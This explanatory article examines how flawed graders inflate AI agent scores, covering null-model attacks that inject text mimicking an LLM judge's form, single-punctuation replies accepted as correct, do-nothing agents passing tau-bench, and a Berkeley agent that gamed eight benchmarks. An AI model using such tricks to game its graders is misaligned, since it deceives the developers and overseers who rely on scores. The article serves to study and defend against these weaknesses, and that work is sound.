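# High scores without quality: testing agents and graders when the grader is flawed

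## What it means for a grader to say nothing about quality

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. To find out how good an agent is, its developers give it a set of tasks and use a grader to score the results. The grader can be a test suite, a script, a rubric, or a second large language model prompted to assess the output (an LLM judge). Few teams can read thousands of code changes or research reports by hand, so automated scores influence which agent leads a leaderboard and which version a company ships. In training, they determine which behaviour a model produces more often. People who use scores in these ways assume that a high score is evidence of good work, but whether it is depends on the grader. Researchers can test a grader by giving it worthless output, or by breaking it on purpose, and checking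 the scores it produces.

### A bug, a patch and two tests

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a typical task. A login page lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The agent gets the code and a description of the bug, and must fix it. Two tests then try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password value, and the page must refuse both.

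The guide's version also includes other checks, such as a rubric for code quality and a look at the security log. Suppose a team keeps only the two tests. An agent could then rewrite the login function so that it refuses everybody. Both tests would pass and the score would be 1, but no customer could log in. The intended quality, meaning the property the score is supposed to measure, is a login that refuses empty passwords and accepts correct ones. The rewritten function lacks that quality despite its score. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a score without delivering the intended quality. Using the term requires no assumption about the agent's motive.

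The guide also distinguishes an agent's transcript, the record of what it wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of things afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the closing message would pass an agent that booked nothing. Such a grader lacks what Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call outcome validity, which means that a positive result truly indicates success at the task.

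### Noise, bias and no information at all

Suppose the login tests run over a network that drops one connection in twenty. Good patches will occasionally fail because of this noise, which has nothing to do with the patch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, calls an error random if, once the true quality is fixed, it does not depend on the task or the output. Repeating the test helps against such errors. If each run has an independent one-in-ten chance of error, the majority verdict of three runs is wrong less than 3% of the time.

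The two login tests have a different fault. They never try a correct password, so a patch that refuses everybody passes every time. This error is systematic because it depends on a property of the output, and averaging over reruns does not remove it. A grader whose score departs from intended quality in this way is a flawed grader (or a biased one, in ordinary statistical language). A model can also learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, whereas it cannot learn when a network will drop a connection. This second difference is central to *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which studies training with faulty graders.

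At the extreme, a flawed grader is uninformative, meaning that good and bad outputs have the same chance of receiving each score. A script that reports success for every patch is uninformative. So is a coin toss, and so is a program that scores patches by counting their characters, if good and bad patches have the same distribution of lengths. The script's results are perfectly reproducible, but a team learns no more about its patches from them than from a coin toss.

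### The pass rate as a formula

Two numbers describe a pass/fail grader. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that it passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it passes. Their difference is Youden's index, J = TPR − FPR, which comes from the study of medical tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, spell out its range. A perfect grader has J = 1. At J = 0 the grader passes good and bad outputs equally often, and below zero it is inverted: bad outputs pass more often than good ones. (The sign of J also matters a great deal during training.)

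Now let an agent produce good outputs a share q of the time. The good outputs contribute TPR × q to its pass rate and the bad ones contribute FPR × (1 − q), so

pass = TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q) = FPR + J × q.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for LLM judges. The right-hand form is easier to think about because it shows that the relation is a straight line. An agent that gets everything wrong still scores FPR, and each point of real improvement adds J points to the score.

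If a grader has TPR = FPR = 0.9, then J is zero and the line is flat. Every agent scores 0.90, whether it repairs every bug or none.

Uninformative graders are the extreme case. A more ordinary bad grader has TPR 0.9 and FPR 0.6. With this grader, an agent with q = 0.2 scores 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66, and an agent with q = 0.5 scores 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. The second agent does good work 30 percentage points more often but scores only 9 points higher. Because the smaller gap is harder to tell from luck, a team needs about eleven times as many tasks to distinguish the agents as confidently as it could with a perfect grader.

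For comparison, Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two real checkers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and the LLM-based one produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If those percentages are rates as defined above, the formula gives the following.

| Grader | TPR | FPR | J | Score at q = 0.2 | Score at q = 0.5 |
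|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| LLM-based checker, MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Lenient grader from the example | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Uninformative grader | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In this table, the worst graders give the highest scores. This isn't always the case, since a grader that fails everything also has J = 0. But a grader that errs towards leniency inflates the scores of weak agents most. Lee and colleagues show that the score overstates true quality whenever q is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The lenient grader therefore overstates the quality of every agent that succeeds less than 86% of the time.

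The formula assumes that every agent has the same TPR and FPR. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) defines both rates separately for each version of an agent, because a new version may make different mistakes or solve problems in ways that are harder for a judge to recognise. Suppose the weaker agent in the example writes bad patches that look unusually convincing, and the grader passes 80% of them instead of 60%. Its score becomes 0.18 + 0.64 = 0.82, which ranks it above an agent that does good work two and a half times as often. J therefore depends on the outputs being graded as well as on the grader, so a value measured on last year's agents may not hold for this year's.

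A grader that awards points instead of a pass or fail is also uninformative about quality if its scores for good outputs have the same distribution as its scores for bad ones.

### When a grader fails good work

Graders also err in the other direction. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, but never the tests. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. A second set passes on the old code and must still pass afterward. This second set would catch the login patch that refuses everybody if one of its tests tries an ordinary login.

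OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, the ones that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct repair doesn't need. For instance, one test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the fault report never mentions, so a valid repair that uses any other name crashes before the test begins. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one problem's description covers a single fault, but its tests check the repair of three.

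The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, which includes 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model kept failing. That makes the sample useful for finding correct patches that the tests reject, but poor for finding bad patches that they accept, so the audit gives no estimate of how often SWE-bench Verified passes bad patches.

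Tests that reject good work lower the TPR in the formula. An agent that repairs every bug scores exactly the TPR, so the TPR is a ceiling on scores. This ceiling can differ between agents. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem texts from its training data. An agent that remembers a published repair can use the names the tests require, while an equally correct repair with different names fails. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken.

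Whether a grader tends to accept bad answers or reject good ones depends on what it checks. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones, and test suites err mostly by passing wrong programs. LLM judges usually err by accepting bad answers, though one reward model passed only 2.0% of bad answers and rejected 39.2% of good ones. Both errors distort scores, but wrongful rejections are more likely to be noticed, because a developer whose correct patch fails has a reason to inspect the tests. Hardly anyone investigates a pass. The experiments below look for undeserved passes.

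### Why a high score cannot reveal the fault

Suppose an agent scores 0.90 and nobody has examined the grader. The score is then the only known number in the formula. The agent's success rate and the grader's pass rates for good and bad outputs are all unknown. A score of 0.90 could come from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and a perfect grader. It could also come from an agent that succeeds half the time and a grader that passes all good outputs and 80% of bad ones, or from an agent that never succeeds and a grader that passes 90% of bad outputs.

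Adding tasks gives a more precise estimate of the pass rate but no more information about quality. With 100 tasks, the standard error on a score of 0.90 is 3 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 0.3 points. Lee and colleagues show that a team can calculate q from the score if it knows TPR and FPR from outputs with human labels, but those labels are information from outside the score.

A grader can be perfectly consistent without measuring quality. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of two graders that both pass everything and therefore agree with each other 100% of the time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a judge that always returns the same verdict is unaffected by irrelevant changes to an output, but also by relevant ones. Ignoring irrelevant changes improves the judge's reliability statistics, which cannot detect that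 it also ignores relevant ones. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that answering any question about the judge itself requires either trusted labels or varied phrasings of its instructions.

The same problem arises when a grader looks for defects and a low score is good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns an LLM judge that monitors transaction agents in commercial use and has a recall of about 0.2 on known failure patterns. If that judge reports no defects, its operators need independent human data to put any upper limit on the true defect rate.

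Differences between agents' scores don't show that a grader measures quality. An uninformative grader that treats all agents alike should tie them, but in the example above, one agent's convincing bad patches produced a spread in the wrong order. A tie is ambiguous too, because equally good agents tie under a perfect grader. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) prove a strong version of this difficulty in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. If the software around a model makes every decision that matters, and the scorer uses only the submission's form and what it reports about itself, then nothing computed from the leaderboard identifies a property of the model.

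Getting from "the tests passed" to "this agent repairs bugs well" therefore takes several inferences. Jarmak lists three conditions for it: the benchmark matches the work in question, the agent had no earlier exposure to the solution, and the grader rejects incorrect work. A validity argument states each inference in such a chain and gives evidence for it. The score is the starting point of the chain and is not evidence for the later inferences.

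### Three kinds of controlled test

To test a grader, researchers need either outputs whose quality is already known or a second measurement. They have found three ways to get one or the other.

The easiest method is to leave the grader unchanged and submit an output known beforehand to lack the intended quality: an empty file, a fixed sentence, or a patch that adds only a comment. Since q is zero by construction, the pass rate equals the FPR for that type of output. Laboratory scientists call this a negative control. A sound measurement should detect nothing, so any detection reveals a fault. Zhu and colleagues used an agent that returns nothing. Zhang and colleagues submitted a set of invented trade records and the correct set to their own benchmark's scorer, and both received 0.987 out of 1.

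When a grader rejects every bad submission in this test, the result shows only that it can reject submissions of that type. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, sent bad patches to an LLM judge at Meta that compares an agent's patch with the one the engineers had merged. Over 142 tasks, the judge passed no comment-only patches, no patches from other tasks and no padding, but it passed 8 to 28% of the patches that contained only the first half of the changed files.

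A second design keeps the outputs and breaks the grader. Shahidi and colleagues also rescored patches that agents had already written, using graders they had damaged in known ways, including one that scored only length. The patches are identical in every condition, so any change in the results comes from the grader. Unlike the content-free submission, this design tests whether a team could tell from the checks it relies on that its grader had stopped working. If a broken grader still yields a believable ranking, such a ranking is weak evidence that the grader works.

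Neither design shows what an agent does when a flawed score is its target. To find out, experimenters let the agent work or train towards a signal they know to be wrong and separately measure what it achieves. Rad and colleagues, for example, corrupted the rewards while training a small model to write Python, and tracked its accuracy on problems held out from training. This design depends on a separate measure that the agent can neither see nor influence and that does not share the grader's flaw. For the login repair, a person could try to log in with the correct password, whereas two more tests with empty passwords would share the grader's flaw.

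## A fixed reply that wins on chatbot leaderboards

The best-known content-free submission is a program that ignores its input and always returns the same text. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, October 2024) calls this a null model and reports that one matched or beat the best verified chatbots on three popular benchmarks. Those benchmarks grade single replies rather than the multi-step work agents do, but they use LLM judges, which developers also use to grade agents.

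### How a judge's verdicts become a score

The three benchmarks are substitutes for human votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people pick the better of two chatbots' replies, but collecting enough votes for a new model can take weeks or months. An LLM judge is much faster. Grading one model costs about $10 on AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard, according to *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025).

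AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge gets a form containing the instruction, the candidate's reply and a reply from a fixed reference model, and it picks the better reply. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4-1106-Preview was both the judge and the reference model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the candidate wins, so a candidate exactly as good as the reference scores 50%. Arena-Hard-Auto works similarly, with 500 harder queries and an older reference model, GPT-4-0314. In MT-Bench, the judge rates each reply from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's reply, and the score is the average over 80 questions.

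Judges tend to prefer long replies. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge chose the longer of two replies 68% of the time (people did so 64% of the time), so a developer could raise a chatbot's raw win rate by making it wordier. AlpacaEval therefore also publishes a length-controlled win rate. A regression model estimates how much of the judge's preference comes from the difference in length, then predicts the win rate for replies of equal length.

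### What the constant reply scored

Zheng and colleagues first tested fixed replies that praise themselves. ChatGPT wrote texts claiming to be accurate, complete and worthy of a top rating, and the null model returned one of them for all 805 instructions. These replies won less than 1% of the time, so a team that stopped there would have concluded that the judge was robust.

The next reply imitated the layout of the judge's form. An LLM judge reads the form and the submission as one stream of text, and this judge treated parts of the submission as parts of the form. Security researchers call this type of weakness prompt injection, and it can arise wherever a language model receives instructions and untrusted text together. An automated search then adjusted the reply to get more favourable judgments. The search used questions from a different public dataset, so the final reply could not contain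 answers to the benchmark questions.

| Entry | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praising constant replies | under 1% | under 1% | – | – |
| Structured constant reply | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Same reply after automated search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified model, before October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |
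| Best community entry, before October 2024 | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |

On AlpacaEval, the optimised reply finished 29 points above the best verified model. The length correction adjusts scores in favour of short replies, so it inflated this constant reply's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the reply and the best verified model were level, because the 0.4-point gap is well inside the margin of error.

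A person would never prefer a reply that ignores the question, so the win rate of such a reply is the judge's false-positive rate. The same judge on the same benchmark can have a rate under 1% for one kind of worthless reply and above 75% for another.

The attack also worked on other judges, but not at first. With Meta's open models Llama 3 8B and 70B as judges, the structured reply won only 2.9% and 0.4% of the time, respectively (length-controlled). After a fresh search against each judge, it won about 95% of the time with both. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were initially harder to mislead because they follow instructions less well.

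Two simple defences failed. The first was to keep the original form secret and publish only paraphrases of it, but a reply tuned on paraphrases still won 92.1% of the time on it, with Llama 3 8B as judge. The second was to filter out text to which a small language model assigns low probability. The filter's threshold had to be loose enough to admit every normal reply from the reference model, and it also admitted the structured reply.

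### Punctuation accepted as a correct answer

Zheng and colleagues had to engineer their reply, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges accept a reply consisting of a single punctuation mark.

These judges seem to have an easier job. They get a question, the correct answer and a response, and must return YES if the response reaches the correct answer. Developers use them, sometimes to provide rewards in training, when answers can take too many forms for a rule to compare. Zhao and colleagues gave twelve judges ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were empty openers, such as "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five test sets, each with 933 to 6,000 questions. The prompt for general-purpose models included an instruction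 to return NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was a false positive.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank space as the correct answer 35.9% of the time, a colon 24.4% of the time, and a comma 0.3% of the time. Its worst result was 53.6%, for "Let's solve this problem step by step." Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a harder set, but never in a broader multi-subject set. For each judge, the table gives the average over all ten responses and five test sets, the worst single result, and the accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges grade ordinary answers.

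| Judge | Average false positives | Worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B trained as a judge) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
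| Master-RM-7B (same, plus empty openers) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined few false positives with good accuracy, and the 32- and 72-billion versions were worse. Letting the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help either. It lowered the average false positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion model but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion model.

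Removing the question from the prompt helped much more. Without it, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. A judge that sees the question may work out the answer itself, find that it matches the reference, and return YES although the response contributed nothing. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the poor results of the larger models, which are better at solving the problems. On a set of open-ended questions, the same change only reduced the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

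### What retraining repaired

The last row of the table shows the retrained judge. Zhao and colleagues started from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all NO, and added them to the set. The first sentence is typically just a statement of what "we need to find". None of the ten test phrases was in the added data. The team then trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the combined set.

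Neither version had any false positives on the three mathematics sets. On the two general sets, the highest rate was 5.4%, for the larger model. Accuracy on ordinary answers remained high. The smaller model agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did, with both scoring 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

Multi-sub RM has the same base model and was trained on the original 160,000 examples without the 20,000 empty openers, so comparing the two judges isolates the openers' effect. Ordinary training as a judge had already cut the average false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the openers cut it to 0.1% and lowered the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. They fixed a real fault, but a smaller one than the contrast with GPT-4o suggests. The fix is also known to work only in a narrow range of cases. Zhao and colleagues note that empty phrases, such as a claim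 to have checked the result, can also come at the end of a solution, and they leave those to future work.

### Why agreement with people can hide the fault

Llama 3 70B graded 92.5% of ordinary answers correctly but accepted four out of five responses that contained no answer. Both can be true because a test of ordinary answers includes hardly any such responses. Comparisons with human graders have the same limitation. Qwen2.5-72B reached a kappa of 0.88 with human graders on 500 responses, but all of them were attempts by a smaller Qwen model to answer the question. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge also looked excellent by this standard. It agreed with the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human annotator, and its ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking.

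Agreement can mislead even when the bad outputs are ordinary, if they are rare. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 LLMs wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each LLM then judged every piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found only about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their FPR was above 75%.

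A judge exactly at those limits, with TPR 0.96 and FPR 0.75, agrees with the experts on 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 91% of the feedback. A script that calls everything valid would agree on 92.5%. Youden's index is 0.21 for the judge and zero for the script, so ranking them by overall agreement wrongly puts the script ahead.

Headline agreement also penalises the strictest judge in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback, more than any other model, and passed 83.8% of valid feedback, less than any other model. Its J is 0.37, but it would agree with the experts only 82% of the time on the same mix of feedback.

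The lenient judge does little harm when the models are good. By the formula for the pass rate, it gives a model with 92.5% valid feedback a score of 94%, but a model with only 50% valid feedback still scores 86%. Like any lenient grader, it inflates the scores of weak models most. A validation study with mostly good outputs won't reveal this unless it reports Cohen's kappa, which is about 0.24 for this judge. Even kappa can't reveal the judge's errors on blank spaces and constant replies if the sample contains none.

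Jain and colleagues tried to correct the scores. A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback, since voting can't help much when each judge misses most of the faults. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%. Their best method fitted the pass-rate formula to all the verdicts, using human labels for five models, and estimated the share of valid feedback to within 1.2 percentage points. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 points. The method still assumes the same TPR and FPR for every model, which would not hold for a null model. The study covers only one type of task.

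### Judges released in 2026

The judges discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier, and there is little direct evidence about newer ones. In late 2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) audited two open-weight models released that year. The audit gave each model 14 types of worthless answer to 471 mathematics problems, with a prompt that told it to reject nonsense. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 84.7% of the problems, but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% and the word "True" on 0.4%, and it rejected the other twelve types every time. Both judges answered without a reasoning phase.

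The older Qwen2.5-7B accepted the brace on 69% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, so the newer generation is an improvement, though an uneven one. The 86% is also a reason to doubt the advice to leave out the question, because this prompt left it out. Zhao and colleagues measured at most 22.2% for the same model on MATH with their own question-free prompt, so the rest of the wording evidently matters a great deal.

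A judge that rarely accepts the published phrases may accept new ones more often. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar in meaning to their own and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16.1% of GSM8K problems. But not every judge has this weakness. In *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, Fujiyama and Shamim (2026) tried the single-token attack on five open-weight judges of security findings. It changed at most 20% of verdicts, and three of the judges never changed theirs.

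The question is still open for closed commercial models, because nobody appears to have published results from either the constant-reply test or the single-token test on the leading ones of 2026. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), from October, reports accuracies between 94.8% and 100% for judges such as GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash using the paper's basic prompt, but Llama 3 70B's record shows why such accuracy can't settle the question. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are still in use, and *JudgeArena* (2026), a software library from August, runs all three.

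### Would anyone submit a constant reply?

An obvious objection is that nobody would enter a null model on a leaderboard. No company would sell a chatbot that gives every prompt the same reply, and a leaderboard's maintainers could catch one by checking for identical replies.

Zheng and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and argue that a cheat could be far less conspicuous. For example, a developer could append the text to genuine replies. When they tried this with GPT-3.5, an ordinary chatbot of the time, its win rate rose above 90% with Llama 3 as judge. A check for identical replies would miss this, but a check for a shared passage would catch it. They also expect that an LLM could write versions that are hard to notice, but they did not test this. The experiment is therefore only partly convincing as a warning about fraud, but its measurement of the judge doesn't depend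 on whether anyone is willing to cheat.

The single-token result weakens the objection more, because nobody chose to submit anything. Zhao and colleagues discovered the fault when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing openers such as "Solution", all fewer than 30 tokens long. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. Three of the openers in the researchers' test came from that run. The researchers added translations of "Solution" and found that punctuation marks could also earn a reward.

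It is less clear how often models come to give such answers without first being taught them. Before training a small Qwen model, Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 of its responses for all 14 types of worthless answer and found 19 instances. When they trained that model against vulnerable judges without first teaching it such answers, none of them became common within 300 steps.

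## Agents that pass benchmark tasks without doing them

Many agent benchmarks have no LLM judge. Their graders inspect what the agent changed, such as a file or a database record, so the wording of a reply can't affect the score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits this kind of grading with "unambiguous success criteria", but a grader with unambiguous criteria can still pass an agent that did nothing.

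### A refund request that needs no action

τ-bench tests agents on customer-service conversations for an airline (50 tasks) and an online shop (115 tasks). A language model plays the customer. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read and write a database of bookings or orders. After the conversation, the grader compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text, such as a number.

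Zhu and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable, and decline. Declining changes nothing in the database, so the expected final database is the same as the starting one. The task also has no required text, so the grader fails an agent that grants the refund and passes one that checks the ticket and explains the rule. But it also passes an agent that refuses every customer without checking anything, and one that ends the conversation without saying anything.

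The last of these agents passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues separately checked the 115 retail tasks and found that an empty conversation passes five of them (about 4%).

τ-bench also has a measure of reliability, the share of tasks that an agent passes on every one of k attempts. For most agents this share falls as k grows, because they sometimes fail tasks they passed before. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for any k.

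A second trivial agent prints all the data it can reach. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the grader only checks whether the required text appears somewhere in the replies.

The grader does catch wrong changes to the database. Zhang and colleagues replayed a successful conversation through it and got a score of 1. The score fell to 0 when they altered the content of one database write, and also when they replaced the required text with a wrong answer. The weakness only affects tasks where the right outcome is no change. Other benchmarks could have the same weakness, since WebArena, OSWorld and several more also grade the state an agent leaves behind, according to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026).

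### The floor of a benchmark

A benchmark's floor is the score of an agent that contributes nothing. The floor depends on which agent is used. On the airline tasks, an agent that stays silent scores 38% and one that prints the data scores 40%. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for agents, used a script that presses random keys. In the first run, random responses passed some criteria too easily, so those criteria were tightened or replaced.

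The 38% floor is the most an agent could gain from these 19 tasks without any skill, so subtracting it from every other score can overcorrect, although Zhu and colleagues write that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38%. A capable agent passes the same tasks legitimately, while a careless one fails them by granting refunds. The GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of them.

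Other models have also scored below the floor. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 evaluations on the 50 airline tasks, all with the same software around the model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, GPT-5 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. If a silent agent would pass the same 19 tasks in this setup, then o3, which passed 10 tasks in total, failed at least nine of those 19.

The floor also makes the higher scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 of the 50 tasks, or 54%. Its success rate on the 31 tasks that a silent agent fails could be anywhere from 26% (8 tasks), if it passed all 19 that a silent agent passes, to 87% (27 tasks), if it passed none of those 19.

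Dropping the 19 tasks would remove this ambiguity, but a benchmark with no such tasks would favour agents that agree to everything. Agents need to refuse some requests and often fail to. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) recorded every database write in 2,160 conversations from a later version of the benchmark. Without extra safeguards, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of the airline conversations. The tasks are worth keeping, but they need a grader that can distinguish an informed refusal from silence. Im's rule-based check can't do so either, because it records a correct refusal whenever a task calls for no write and the agent makes none.

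### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity from outcome validity, which a benchmark lacks if its tests accept a wrong patch. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A task violates this condition if the agent can reach the answer key or if nobody can complete the task. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, had the second problem because websites had changed since its release. The changes broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

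The silent agent is harder to classify. The paper's main text treats it as a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without knowing any ticket rules. But the paper's assessment sheet gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and records the fault under outcome validity, where two items require expected answers to be too complex to match by guessing or making trivial changes.

Both readings are defensible, because the answer depends on what the task requires. If the agent only had to leave the booking unchanged, the silent agent succeeded and the task was too easy. If it also had to answer the customer, it failed and the grader wrongly passed it. A customer who asked for a refund and got no reply would presumably consider that a failure.

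The distinction organises the paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has ten items on task validity, such as whether the agent is isolated from the answers, and twenty on outcome validity, sorted by grading method. Another thirteen cover reporting. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and gave each benchmark one point for every item it satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting.

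The last reporting item is the results of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, satisfied it, by including the results of a search engine. The omission matters for benchmarks other than τ-bench too. On WebArena, which tests web navigation, a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of tasks. The correct answer to some WebArena tasks is "N/A", and the benchmark's LLM judge accepts an empty reply to them.

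Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One of the original graders looked for traces of an attack in a log without confirming that the attack had worked. The full revision reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points.

But people using a checklist can still miss flaws. SWE-bench Verified received full marks on all ten task-validity items, including one on vulnerabilities in the implementation. Yet in 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley passed nearly all of the benchmark's tasks without repairing any code.

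### Later versions of τ-bench

τ²-bench, released in 2025, added a telecom setting. Its October 2025 release still graded airline and retail tasks by the final database and the required text, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026). Version 1.0.0, from March 2026, keeps that rule for the airline. For 112 retail tasks it adds an LLM judge that checks statements about the conversation, but only 40 of the tasks have any statements to check.

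The documentation of an evaluation tool, EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, includes a task record that shows the gap. A customer wants to cancel a reservation and insists on a refund. The record lists no expected actions and no required text. It includes the sentence "Agent should refuse to proceed with the cancellation", but the airline score doesn't use it. Even if it did, an LLM judge could accept silence as a refusal, much as WebArena's judge accepts an empty reply.

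A silent agent may do worse on the newer versions. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) notes that τ²-bench's evaluator scores a conversation only if the agent or the customer ended it. In its experiment, which cut conversations short, only handing the customer to a human could earn points, and a trained controller chose to do so at all 6,771 decisions. A fairer test of the minimum score would be an agent that immediately hands every customer to a human, which leaves the bookings unchanged and ends the conversation properly.

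Nobody seems to have published a score for either agent on the later versions, so we don't know how much they would score there without doing the tasks. The airline tasks still use the rule that let a silent agent pass. Both agents would probably score lower on the telecom tasks, because those require troubleshooting, and *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes giving up too early as the main failure there.

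Princeton researchers instead removed faulty tasks from the original airline set. Their page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as having known problems in grading or specification, which also makes the scores above less reliable. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. The reasons for excluding tasks include wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the policy, and ambiguous descriptions. They don't include passing a silent agent, so such an agent may get a substantial score on the cleaned set too.

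### An agent that looks for undeserved passes

In April 2026, a team at UC Berkeley reported on an agent that, unlike the do-nothing agent, tries to raise its score. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that it scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks.

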